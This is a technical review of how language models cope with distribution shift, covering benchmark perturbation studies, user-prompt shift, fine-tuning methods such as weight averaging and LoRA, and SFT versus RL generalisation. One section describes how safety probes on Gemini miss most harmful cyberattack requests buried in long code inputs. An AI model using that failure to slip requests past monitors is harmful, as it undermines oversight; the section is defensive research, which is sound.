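#### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added to each problem a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, and scores fell by up to 65%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, describes a rerun from March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The large fall reappeared at first but shrank drastically without the problems in which the added detail could reasonably change the calculation. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from defensible readings of ambiguous questions. This is a single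 informal rerun, but it covers newer models than the other replies.

#### The numeric-remapping study

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, altered problems automatically and tried to keep the numbers small. Their program uses a language model to extract a formula from a problem, picks new values, recalculates the answer and edits the text. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, 72 in total. In the new version, she sells to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, 36 in total.

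They altered only problems that GPT-OSS, an open 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, had solved. They gave the new versions to GPT-OSS and two other open models and reported how far each model's score fell from 100%. The table lists these drops alongside the models' scores on all the original questions.

| Dataset | Model | All original questions (%) | Altered questions (%) | Reported fall (points) |
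|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma4 (31B) | 81.35 | 74.18 | 25.82 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 82.95 | 80.60 | 19.40 |
| | GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.25 | 87.84 | 12.16 |
| MAWPS | Gemma4 (31B) | 94.47 | 98.25 | 1.75 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 88.43 | 96.62 | 3.38 |
| | GPT-OSS (120B) | 95.94 | 98.81 | 1.19 |
| MultiArith | Gemma4 (31B) | 97.83 | 98.42 | 1.58 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 95.67 | 98.25 | 1.75 |
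| | GPT-OSS (120B) | 98.83 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1 had not solved all of the originals, so 100% is the wrong baseline for them. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of shorter problems, all three models scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, probably because the selection removed the hardest questions.

On GSM8K, Gemma4 was 7 points below its own overall score and DeepSeek-R1 was 2 points below. The true drops are probably larger, because problems that GPT-OSS can solve are likely to be easier for the other models too. Their scores on the original versions of the altered problems would show how large the drops are. For GPT-OSS, the correct baseline is 100% by construction, but a model whose answers vary between runs would also score below 100% if it took the same questions again.

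Faulty questions may account for some of the GSM8K result. A quantity can appear twice in a problem, and if the program updates only one mention, the stored answer is wrong. Barker and colleagues filtered strictly for this, keeping 732 of 1,885 altered GSM8K problems (39%), compared with over 93% on the other two datasets. They relied mainly on automatic checks and accept that some errors may remain. Any such errors would be most common in GSM8K, where the wording is most varied and the models did worst.

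Some recent open models may still lose several points of accuracy when the numbers in a GSM8K problem change, but the study doesn't give a reliable figure. There is no good evidence that such changes substantially lower the strongest current models' accuracy on problems this simple.

### Models with known training data

Researchers don't have to guess about contamination if they choose the training data or can inspect it. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes models contaminated on purpose. The clean version of each model is trained on 1,840 general instructions and 660 questions from GSM8K's training set. The contaminated versions are trained on the GSM8K test set, either in its original wording or in paraphrases that keep the numbers and answers. Because both the clean and contaminated versions are trained on GSM8K problems, a difference between them reflects exposure to the test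 itself.

Even here, "clean" describes only the tuning. The base models are Llama-2-7B, Gemma-4-E2B and Pythia-12B. Only Pythia's pretraining corpus is public, so readers cannot check whether the other two were pretrained on the test questions.

Training from scratch on generated data, as Behnia et al. and Ma et al. did, removes this doubt. "Out of distribution" has an exact meaning in such studies, and researchers can change one property of the training data to see its effect. However, the models are small and their data is artificial. These studies can show that a gap in the training data leads to failure, but not how often a web-sized corpus has such a gap.

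### Changes in what users ask

For a deployed assistant, the inputs that matter are its users' prompts. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, present a framework called LENS for studying how these change. Their data comes from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing their data. They kept 479,000 first prompts in English with the models' answers, and compared three kinds of groups:

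- Time: 12 periods of equal size between April 2023 and May 2024, which they call months.
- Users: eight groups, according to how early people appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. Internet addresses stand in for users.
- Regions: California, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Krasnodar Krai, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

This gave 192 shifts (64 over time, 56 between user groups and 72 between regions). Seegmiller and Preum tuned three base models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. For each shift, a model tuned on the source group and an "oracle" tuned on the target group answered the same 100 prompts from the target group. GPT-4o judged which answer to each prompt was better. This is a head-to-head version of the target drop.

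| Shift | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Source model loses (%) | Source model wins (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44.4 | 37.1 | 15.9 |
| User group | 0.61 | 87.2 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Region | 0.05 | 88.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 |

(MAUVE compares two collections of text after a model has turned them into vectors. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96, and values near 0 mean little overlap. The rates don't quite add up to 100% in the published results.)

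#### What the 73% means

Seegmiller and Preum summarise their results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The figure is the average of the three loss rates, which count a narrow loss the same as a useless answer, so it does not measure how far accuracy fell. The right baseline for it is 42%, the share of comparisons that each of two equally good models would lose if they tied 16% of the time.

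By that standard, the effect of time is mild. The source model lost 44.4% of its comparisons with the oracle and won 37.1%, so the oracle won about 54% of those that had a winner. The oracle's margin was 4 points for Llama3-8B and about 9 for both Qwen models, so the larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one. The margin tended to grow with the delay. On prompts from month 7, Qwen2.5-7B trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons with an oracle trained on months 0 to 7 and won 30%.

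The average is so mild partly because the design gives the two models overlapping training data. For month 7, at the shortest delay, an oracle trained on months 0 to 7 is compared with a model trained on months 0 to 6, so only an eighth of the oracle's data comes from the new month. In comparisons between user groups or regions, the training sets have no group in common.

The time result may also reflect more than a change in prompts. The answers in WildChat come from various OpenAI models, and if better models wrote the later answers, the oracle had better examples to imitate. The later prompts are also new only relative to the tuning data, because Qwen2.5 came out after the last of them and its pretraining could have included some of this data.

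#### Can the other results be right?

Win rates of 1 to 2% are extraordinary for two models with the same base, the same tuning method and equally large training sets. Even a clearly weaker model usually produces the better answer now and then, or benefits from a judge's mistake. Several explanations come to mind, and none of them is satisfactory:

- *Unequal training data.* The training sets have 10,000 prompts for time and user groups and 5,000 for regions, but the two models in a comparison always have the same number.
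- *Language.* The filter for English was imperfect, and one of the published examples from Paris is in French. But 20 of the 72 regional shifts are between US states. Even if every win had occurred in those 20, the source model would have won only 3.7% of them.
- *A bias in the judge towards the first or second answer.* Seegmiller and Preum told GPT-4o to ignore the order but don't report swapping the answers. If the oracle always came in the same position, this could inflate its wins. It should then have done so over time as well, where the results are close.
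- *Near-copies.* Some heavy users sent the same template again and again with small changes. Removing exact duplicates leaves these in, so an oracle may have trained on close copies of the test prompts, complete with OpenAI's answers. This would be contamination of the comparison model. But it should matter much less for people who sent few prompts, and the loss rates hardly vary between shifts (their standard deviation is 4 points).
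- *The shift itself.* User groups differ less from each other than the time periods do, according to MAUVE, yet the loss rate is twice as high.

Nor can a few badly trained models be the reason if the same 81 models served throughout. The model for group A then loses to the model for group B on B's prompts and beats it on A's. It is unclear whether they did. The appendix estimates 774 hours of computing for training at about two hours per run, which would mean 387 runs. (The advertised total of 4.68 million training prompts counts a training set again for each shift. The training sets of 81 models would add up to about 675,000.)

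A difference in procedure between the time comparisons and the others therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as a huge effect of domain shift. Tuning two models on separate samples from the same user group and comparing them on that group's prompts would help to find such a difference, because the two should perform about equally well. Randomising the order of the answers and testing on users absent from all the training data would address the other doubts. Until someone runs these checks, the time result is the usable one, and it suggests that a model tuned on older prompts falls behind slowly.

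### Reward models and safety classifiers

Models that judge text also face domain shift. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the text another model writes, and those scores are used to update the writing model. Each update can change what that model writes, so training itself can shift the text away from the examples the reward model was trained on.

Safety classifiers have to handle whatever users send. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, here those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it needs much less compute than a second language model would.

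Users can submit very long inputs, such as a whole code repository, but training on them takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained most probes on short inputs and tested them on long ones, which they made by placing a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of code. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each classifier missed and the share of harmless long inputs that it wrongly flagged.

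| Classifier | Missed, short (%) | Missed, long (%) | False alarms, long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the input | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Attention probe, highest single-token scores | 8.35 | 0.0 | 43.97 |
| Attention probe over short windows | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |

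The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. It missed about a tenth of the harmful requests in short inputs and almost nine tenths in long ones. In a long input, a few suspicious tokens have little effect on an average over several hundred thousand others. Kramár and colleagues also used short inputs to set the alarm threshold, so it may not have suited the scores from long inputs.

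Training on long inputs solved the problem but took 22 times as much compute. Using only the highest-scoring tokens caught every harmful request but also flagged 44% of harmless inputs, so the miss rate alone would have been very misleading. The probe in the last row computes a score for each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. It performed almost as well as the probe trained on long inputs, although it saw none in training.

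## Why does fine-tuning reduce robustness, and can the loss be avoided?

Fine-tuning on a dataset almost always raises a model's score on new examples from the same source. The gain is usually smaller on text from other sources, and the model can even do worse there than before tuning.

### Evidence from question answering

The broadest evidence on language models comes from Awadalla and colleagues, who tested about 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. Any examples the models learned from, in tuning or in the prompt, came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The other 15 test sets include questions about Reddit posts, New York Times articles, film plots and medical papers.

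Awadalla and colleagues fitted a baseline trend between a model's SQuAD score and its average score on 15 other datasets. They used fully fine-tuned models with a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Different transformer architectures all fell on this trend. Zero-shot and in-context models scored well above fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score on the other datasets. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher than the best in-context model on SQuAD, but their averages on the other datasets were similar.

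The distance above the trend probably overstates the advantage of not fine-tuning a model, because SQuAD is in-distribution only for the models fine-tuned on it. The equal scores on the other datasets don't depend on the trend line, but they come from two different models, so they can't show how fine-tuning changes either one.

A better test is to tune the same model on more and more examples. When Awadalla and colleagues did this with GPT models, going from 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples raised the SQuAD score and lowered effective robustness. Effective robustness can fall even when OOD scores rise. Under the hypothetical trend line used earlier, logit(OOD) = 0.8 × logit(ID) − 0.6, if a model moves from 60% ID and 55% OOD to 80% ID and 65% OOD, its effective robustness falls from 11.8 points to 2.5.

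Robustness also depended on how a model gave its answers. Some models learned to write out the answer using their existing next-word prediction layer instead of a new output layer. With few tuning examples, these models lay above the trend, while models with a new output layer stayed on it. The most robust, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, were also the only models in this few-example group with more than a billion parameters, so their size may be the reason.

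Some datasets did not follow the average pattern:

- On new questions about Wikipedia, all models scored about as well as on SQuAD, tuned or not.
- On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, most untuned models had no advantage. The exceptions were GPT-J and OPT-175B.
- On DROP, another set based on Wikipedia, scores rose quickly once a tuned model passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. Here, tuning on the full dataset clearly helped.

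All of this evidence comes from one source dataset, and most of it from one training run per model. Repeated runs of RoBERTa-large did not differ much in average robustness.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation that starts with the new output layer. A pretrained network turns an input into features, a list of numbers that summarise it, and the output layer turns these into an answer. The features come from long pretraining, but a new output layer starts with random weights, and full fine-tuning changes both at once.

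They analyse the simplest network in which this can happen. A matrix B turns the input x into features Bx, and the output layer v turns these into a single number, v·Bx. For training inputs xᵢ with correct outputs yᵢ, the loss is the sum of the squared errors. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the features by

ΔB = 2η Σ (yᵢ − v·Bxᵢ) v xᵢᵀ.

The term in brackets is the model's error on example i. A random output layer makes large errors, so the features change a lot at first. The last factor, xᵢᵀ, determines the directions in which they change. If a direction u is at right angles to every tuning input, then xᵢᵀu = 0 and ΔBu = 0, so the features change only along directions that occur in the tuning data. The output layer adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

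Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already produced the perfect feature, x₁ + x₂. The model multiplies this feature by a weight v, which should therefore be 1, but x₂ is zero in all the tuning data. If v starts at 0 and the learning rate is very small, full fine-tuning ends with the feature 1.27x₁ + x₂ and v = 0.79, because such training keeps v² − b² constant, where b is the feature's weight on x₁. The model now predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is correct on the tuning data but 21% too low for an input that consists only of x₂. If v starts at 2, the model ends up predicting x₁ + 1.82x₂. If only v is trained, it reaches 1 and the model is correct for all inputs.

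For the general case, Kumar and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning satisfies

√(OOD error) ≥ √σ × [(c/√k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε].

The important quantities are φ, which measures how far the initial output layer is from the correct one, and ε, the error in the pretrained features. The true function has weights w, and k is the number of features. The term c is the cosine of the largest angle between the directions the features use and those missing from the tuning data, and σ is the strength of the out-of-distribution inputs in their weakest direction.

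With perfect features (ε = 0), the bound is positive whenever φ and c are, whereas training only the output layer gives zero OOD error. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early cannot bring the error below it. With poor features, the right-hand side can be negative, which makes the bound uninformative.

### Training the output layer first

The formula for ΔB suggests, as a remedy, training the output layer alone before training the whole network, so that the errors are already small when the features start to change. In the example above, v would be 1 by then and the features would not change.

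Kumar and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, with ten distribution shifts.

| Method | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The two-step method had the highest average accuracy both in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD), and needed about as much compute as full fine-tuning. A large part of its OOD gain comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where accuracy rose from 55.5% to 80.7%. Without DomainNet, the average OOD gain falls from 9.6 to 7.9 percentage points.

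Two further results support the theory. Full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3% when its learning rate and stopping point were chosen on the OOD test data, against 67.1% for training the output layer alone. Full fine-tuning did better than training the output layer alone when the shift was tiny and when the features came from a weaker pretrained model (71% against 66% OOD on a dataset of animal photographs), and the theory allows for both exceptions.

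A third result fits the simple account less well. On those animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. ID features moved more, as predicted, but OOD features moved 89% as far, and under the simple account they should not move in the directions that matter. Training the output layer first reduced both movements by a factor of 17 to 19. The method may therefore help mainly by preserving the pretrained features in general, and less by keeping ID and OOD features consistent with each other.

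#### Does it work for text?

In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) repeated the experiment with RoBERTa-base on 13 text classification datasets, including four sentiment datasets from BOSS. Training the output layer first again gave better results than full fine-tuning, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and changed the features less.

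A second reason they found for the smaller change is that training the output layer alone makes its weights much larger. On RTE, a small inference dataset, the norm (overall size) of these weights grew from 0.78 to 31.0, while full fine-tuning left it at 0.78. In their approximation, doubling the output weights doubles the effect of a training step on the features but quadruples the resulting effect on the outputs, so the same change in output needs only half the change in features.

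Large output weights can also make a model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 points with the two-step method and 53 with full fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant fitted on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) describes the same method applied to BERT on the inference dataset MNLI. When the output layer was trained first, the runs no longer split sharply into those that use sentence structure and those that largely ignore word order, and scores on HANS shifted slightly. The runs also became more alike, so there is less to gain from combining them.

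These are small classifiers with a new, randomly initialized output layer. Chatbot developers normally keep the layer that predicts the next word, so there is no random layer to cause the initial damage. This may be why, in the question-answering study, the models that generated their answers were more robust. But the GPT models in that study also lost effective robustness as the number of examples grew, so a random output layer can't be the whole explanation.

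### Averaging the weights before and after tuning

Instead of controlling how the weights change, a developer can undo part of the change afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average each weight of the pretrained model with the same weight of the tuned model:

w = (1 − a) w_pretrained + a w_tuned.

WiSE-FT interpolates between the weights of the pretrained model (a = 0) and the fine-tuned model (a = 1). The WiSE-FT paper recommends a = 0.5 when nothing is known about the target domain. The method produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either of the originals.

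Their main experiments used CLIP, which can classify images without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted versions of that dataset, including sketches and artistic renditions.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fully tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the two (a = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Here fine-tuning did reduce OOD accuracy itself, by 4.8 points. The averaged model was better than both originals on both measures.

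#### Why the average can beat both models

The reason is clearest when fine-tuning changes only the output layer, because averaging the weights then averages the two models' raw output scores. Suppose the pretrained model scores the right class for a sketch 4 points above a wrong one, and the tuned model scores the wrong class 1 point above the right one. The averaged model puts the right class 1.5 points ahead. On an ordinary photograph, the tuned model may correct the pretrained one in the same way.

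Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned models works if they make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is more often right. Wortsman and colleagues found that both conditions held. When the two models disagreed, the averaged model's prediction matched the fine-tuned model's more often on ImageNet and the pretrained model's more often on four of the five distribution shifts. The averaged model scored 75.9% on the shifts, compared with 73.4% for the pretrained model and 72.6% for the fine-tuned model. On ImageNet, it scored 1.5 points below the fine-tuned model.

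When fine-tuning changes all the layers, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging outputs. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a model no better than guessing. A fine-tuned model, however, starts from the pretrained one and seems to stay close enough for accuracy to remain high along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues observed this high accuracy but leave open why it occurs and how the errors on the two domains are related.

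#### When it fails

Weight averaging requires a pretrained model that can already make predictions for the task. A BERT classifier's output layer is new, so it has no pretrained weights to average with, although one could first train that layer alone and average the resulting model with the fine-tuned one.

It is unclear how good the pretrained model must be for weight averaging to help. On photographs from wildlife cameras, CLIP scored below 30% before tuning, yet Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 points OOD by averaging. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports no benefit on the same dataset, where several tuning methods did better without averaging. On DomainNet, where CLIP was already strong, averaging improved every method. Giving a poor pretrained model half the weight in the average can evidently do harm, but averaging doesn't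 always fail when the starting score is low.

*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) tested weight averaging in speech recognition and found that the error rate rose steadily as the weights moved back towards the pretrained model. The test recordings came from sources that also supplied training data, so the experiment shows that averaging increased in-distribution error. It didn't test whether averaging helps on new kinds of speech.

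The straight line between two models' weights can also pass through a region of high loss, as it does between fine-tuned BERT models that treat word order differently. Averaging the weights of text models can therefore produce a poor model, though this evidence comes from pairs of fine-tuned models, not from a fine-tuned model and the pretrained model it started from.

For language models, the evidence is much less direct than for images. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the method to models such as Gemma-2-2B, but averages an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. The averaged model was more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in several attempts. This gain reflects more varied answers and doesn't show that the model copes better with a new domain.

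### Staying close to the base model

Much of the recent work on language models studies forgetting, which is the loss of performance on earlier tasks when a model learns something new. This is related to domain shift, where the task stays the same but the text changes. A model that keeps its general abilities can draw on them in a new domain, but a low forgetting score doesn't prove that the newly learned task will transfer.

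#### Low-rank adapters

LoRA, the most popular method for fine-tuning with few trainable weights, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds the product of two small trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, it trains about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. LoRA limits the rank of the change to W, but the change can still be large.

In the question-answering study, LoRA, other adapters, FreeLB and the related method RXF were not noticeably more or less robust than full fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato give a theoretical reason to expect this of LoRA. In the linear model above, and under their approximation, LoRA differs from full fine-tuning mainly in how strongly the features respond, and the developer's settings determine the difference.

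Newer studies of forgetting have produced conflicting results. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when BERT-base learned several tasks in sequence, average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But final average accuracy was lower with LoRA (59.5%) than with full fine-tuning (64.5%), so the LoRA model had learned the tasks less well to begin with.

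*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) taught Qwen2.5 models clinical guidelines and then tested the models on five unrelated benchmarks. With the larger training set, scores on these benchmarks fell by an average of 6.0 points after LoRA and 4.7 points after full fine-tuning. LoRA models also scored lower than fully fine-tuned ones on questions about the guidelines.

The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning is. Testing each method at only one learning rate can therefore favour either one. A fair comparison would vary the learning rate and compare forgetting at equal scores on the new task.

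#### Learning rates and distance penalties

The learning rate affects robustness in full fine-tuning too. Wortsman and colleagues found that changing it tenfold altered CLIP's accuracy by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under distribution shift. A developer who sees only in-distribution scores could easily pick the less robust model.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text. Models with only 6 million parameters were trained on English, then fine-tuned on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Models fine-tuned at a lower learning rate forgot less English but needed more steps.

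A developer can also add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The simplest version penalises the squared distance between the old and new weights. In the CLIP experiments, no strength of this penalty matched the results of weight averaging. But weights are an indirect measure of what a model does, and recent work on language models mostly penalises changes in the output probabilities instead, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

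KL(p₀‖p) = average of [log p₀(x) − log p(x)] over texts x written by the base model.

Here p₀(x) and p(x) are the probabilities that the base model and the tuned model assign to a text x. Tuning can't change p₀, so reducing the divergence means raising p(x) on text the base model has written. To do this, the developer has the base model generate text without a prompt and mixes it into the tuning data. The method doesn't require the original training data. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) uses it for Olmo-1B and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

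*RL's Razor* (2025) provides some support for penalising changes in output. With both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a model's KL divergence from its base model on the new task was a good predictor of how much it forgot.

Penalties can also be combined with LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes to the adapter weights that matter most to the model's existing knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports severe forgetting with ordinary LoRA tuning. Adding a weak KL penalty and mixing general text similar to the pretraining data into training reduced forgetting more than sevenfold without impairing learning of the new task. A penalty ten times as strong almost eliminated forgetting but slowed learning a little.

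The choice of tuning examples can have a similar effect. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) finds that tuning on answers written by a language model harms performance on other tasks less than tuning on the dataset's own answers. Model-written answers contain fewer words to which the model being tuned assigns low probability, and excluding such words from the loss helped about as much. This is consistent with the formula for ΔB, in which large errors cause large changes.

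#### Mixing in general data

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) points out that mixing general text into the tuning data, known as replay, amounts to adding the pretraining loss as a penalty. In the English and Spanish experiment, replay let models learn quickly with a high learning rate without forgetting much English.

Replay can improve performance on the new task, even though part of the training goes to other data. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the right share of web text in the second stage, the models reached a loss for which ordinary fine-tuning would have needed up to 1.87 times as much target data. The gain was small for code (1.09 times).

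Replay also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque, a language that makes up 0.035% of one large web crawl. According to Kotha and Liang, replay helps most when the target domain was rare in pretraining. When they moved three quarters of the target data into the first stage, replay no longer helped. All these gains were measured on the tuning domain, so they show that replay need not reduce accuracy there, but not that it improves transfer to a third domain.

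The benefit is also not universal. In the Brazilian healthcare study, a training mix with 50% general English web text preserved slightly more performance on the unrelated benchmarks when the training set was small, with even less benefit when it was larger. It lowered scores on the medical questions in both cases. The web text was a stand-in for Qwen's undisclosed pretraining data, and half may have been too large a share.

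A developer who controls pretraining can also include the specialist text from the start. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) finds that this helps most when the domain would otherwise be underrepresented. The advantage over introducing the domain later persisted however much general data the developers replayed at that stage.

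## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce answers that a person or another model has written. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a reward for each one determines how the weights change. A widespread view is that SFT memorises and RL generalises, a slogan taken from the title of a 2025 paper. Most direct comparisons with short SFT runs support this view, but later studies attribute much of the difference to the training data and the length of training.

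In this debate, "generalise" refers both to learning a skill that also works outside the training domain and to retaining existing skills. A training method can be good for one and bad for the other.

### What the two objectives change

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. SFT minimises

−log p(y*|x),

averaged over a dataset of questions with reference answers y*. RL maximises the average reward

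J = Σ p(y|x) r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, its gradient is

∇J = Σ p(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log p(y|x).

Both methods raise the log-probability of certain answers. SFT does this for the answers in its dataset, however unlikely the model is to produce them. RL weights each answer by its reward and by how often the model already produces it. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an RL step is on average the same as an SFT step on the model's own correct answers, up to a scale factor.

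Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 15% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and gets it wrong in the other 80%. Many RL set-ups add a penalty β × KL(p‖p₀) for moving away from the starting model p₀. The ideal solution is then

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

If exp(1/β) is 16, method A rises to 60%, method B rises to 20% and wrong answers fall to 20%. The ratio of A to B is unchanged, and a method that the model never used stays at zero. SFT on a teacher's method C would instead move probability to C. (This is an idealisation. All answers share the same weights, so in practice training on some answers also changes others.)

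Most of the studies here use GRPO, a form of RL that samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer by

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in only about 8% of groups of eight, which is one reason developers often run some SFT first.

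Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, report results that fit this account. Their test items combine familiar words and rules in new ways, such as "jump twice and turn left" after training on other combinations of the same parts. GRPO with a simple right-or-wrong reward, after an SFT warm-up, beat SFT in all 16 comparisons, by 0.3 to 6.6 points. The gain was mainly in the model's top answer. With many attempts per question, the two methods did about equally well, so the SFT models could often produce the right answer but ranked it too low.

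### Does a newly learned skill transfer?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it under new rules, which were stated in the prompt. In a card game, the model combines four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

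| Test under the new rule | Before (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

(The card scores are shares of games solved, and the navigation scores are shares of correct steps.)

The SFT losses are most striking in navigation, where the model scored 1.3%. Picking at random among the four new directions should score higher, so the model probably kept answering in compass terms rather than losing its ability to navigate.

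Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They built "fake" environments in which the prompt announces new commands but the scoring still expects the old ones. SFT models mostly did almost as well there as on the original task, because they had learned to ignore the instructions, which were identical in every training example.

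Lin and colleagues remedied this by varying the instructions during training. For Sokoban, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with four random words in each training example and defined them in the prompt. For the card game, they trained on several values for the face cards. Success under unseen instructions rose markedly, success in the fake environments collapsed, and accuracy on the original task hardly changed.

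Varied instructions did not help with harder puzzles, such as larger grids or five cards instead of four, so Lin and colleagues also added worked reasoning to the training answers. With both changes, SFT matched or beat their RL baselines. However, the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first tuned on each task with RL. Their result therefore shows that SFT can pass on what an RL model has learned, but not that RL was unnecessary.

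#### Does RL only restore what SFT destroyed?

In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy on the card game throughout SFT and the RL that followed. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising.

| Model | Early SFT peak (%) | End of SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52 | 8.97 | 15.38 |
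| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67 | 17.09 | 19.66 |

RL did not raise either model above its early peak, and it somewhat reduced accuracy under the training rule. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly restores abilities that SFT has damaged, but can't fully restore them once SFT has gone on too long. Stopping SFT earlier would have had much the same effect on these two scores.

The paper is an early draft, and its figures should be read with care. It reports that RL recovered 85% of Llama's loss, but the scores in the table give 75%. Every score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 234, so the test set probably has 234 questions. If so, Qwen's recovery would amount to six questions, which could easily be due to chance, since a score near 17% would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Llama's recovery would be 15 questions, which is more convincing.

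Chu and colleagues' scores on the text-based card game are consistent with the same test size. If the test was that size, RL gained eight correct answers, which could be due to chance, while SFT lost 19, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The card game results are therefore stronger evidence that prolonged SFT on a fixed prompt harms performance than that RL improves it.

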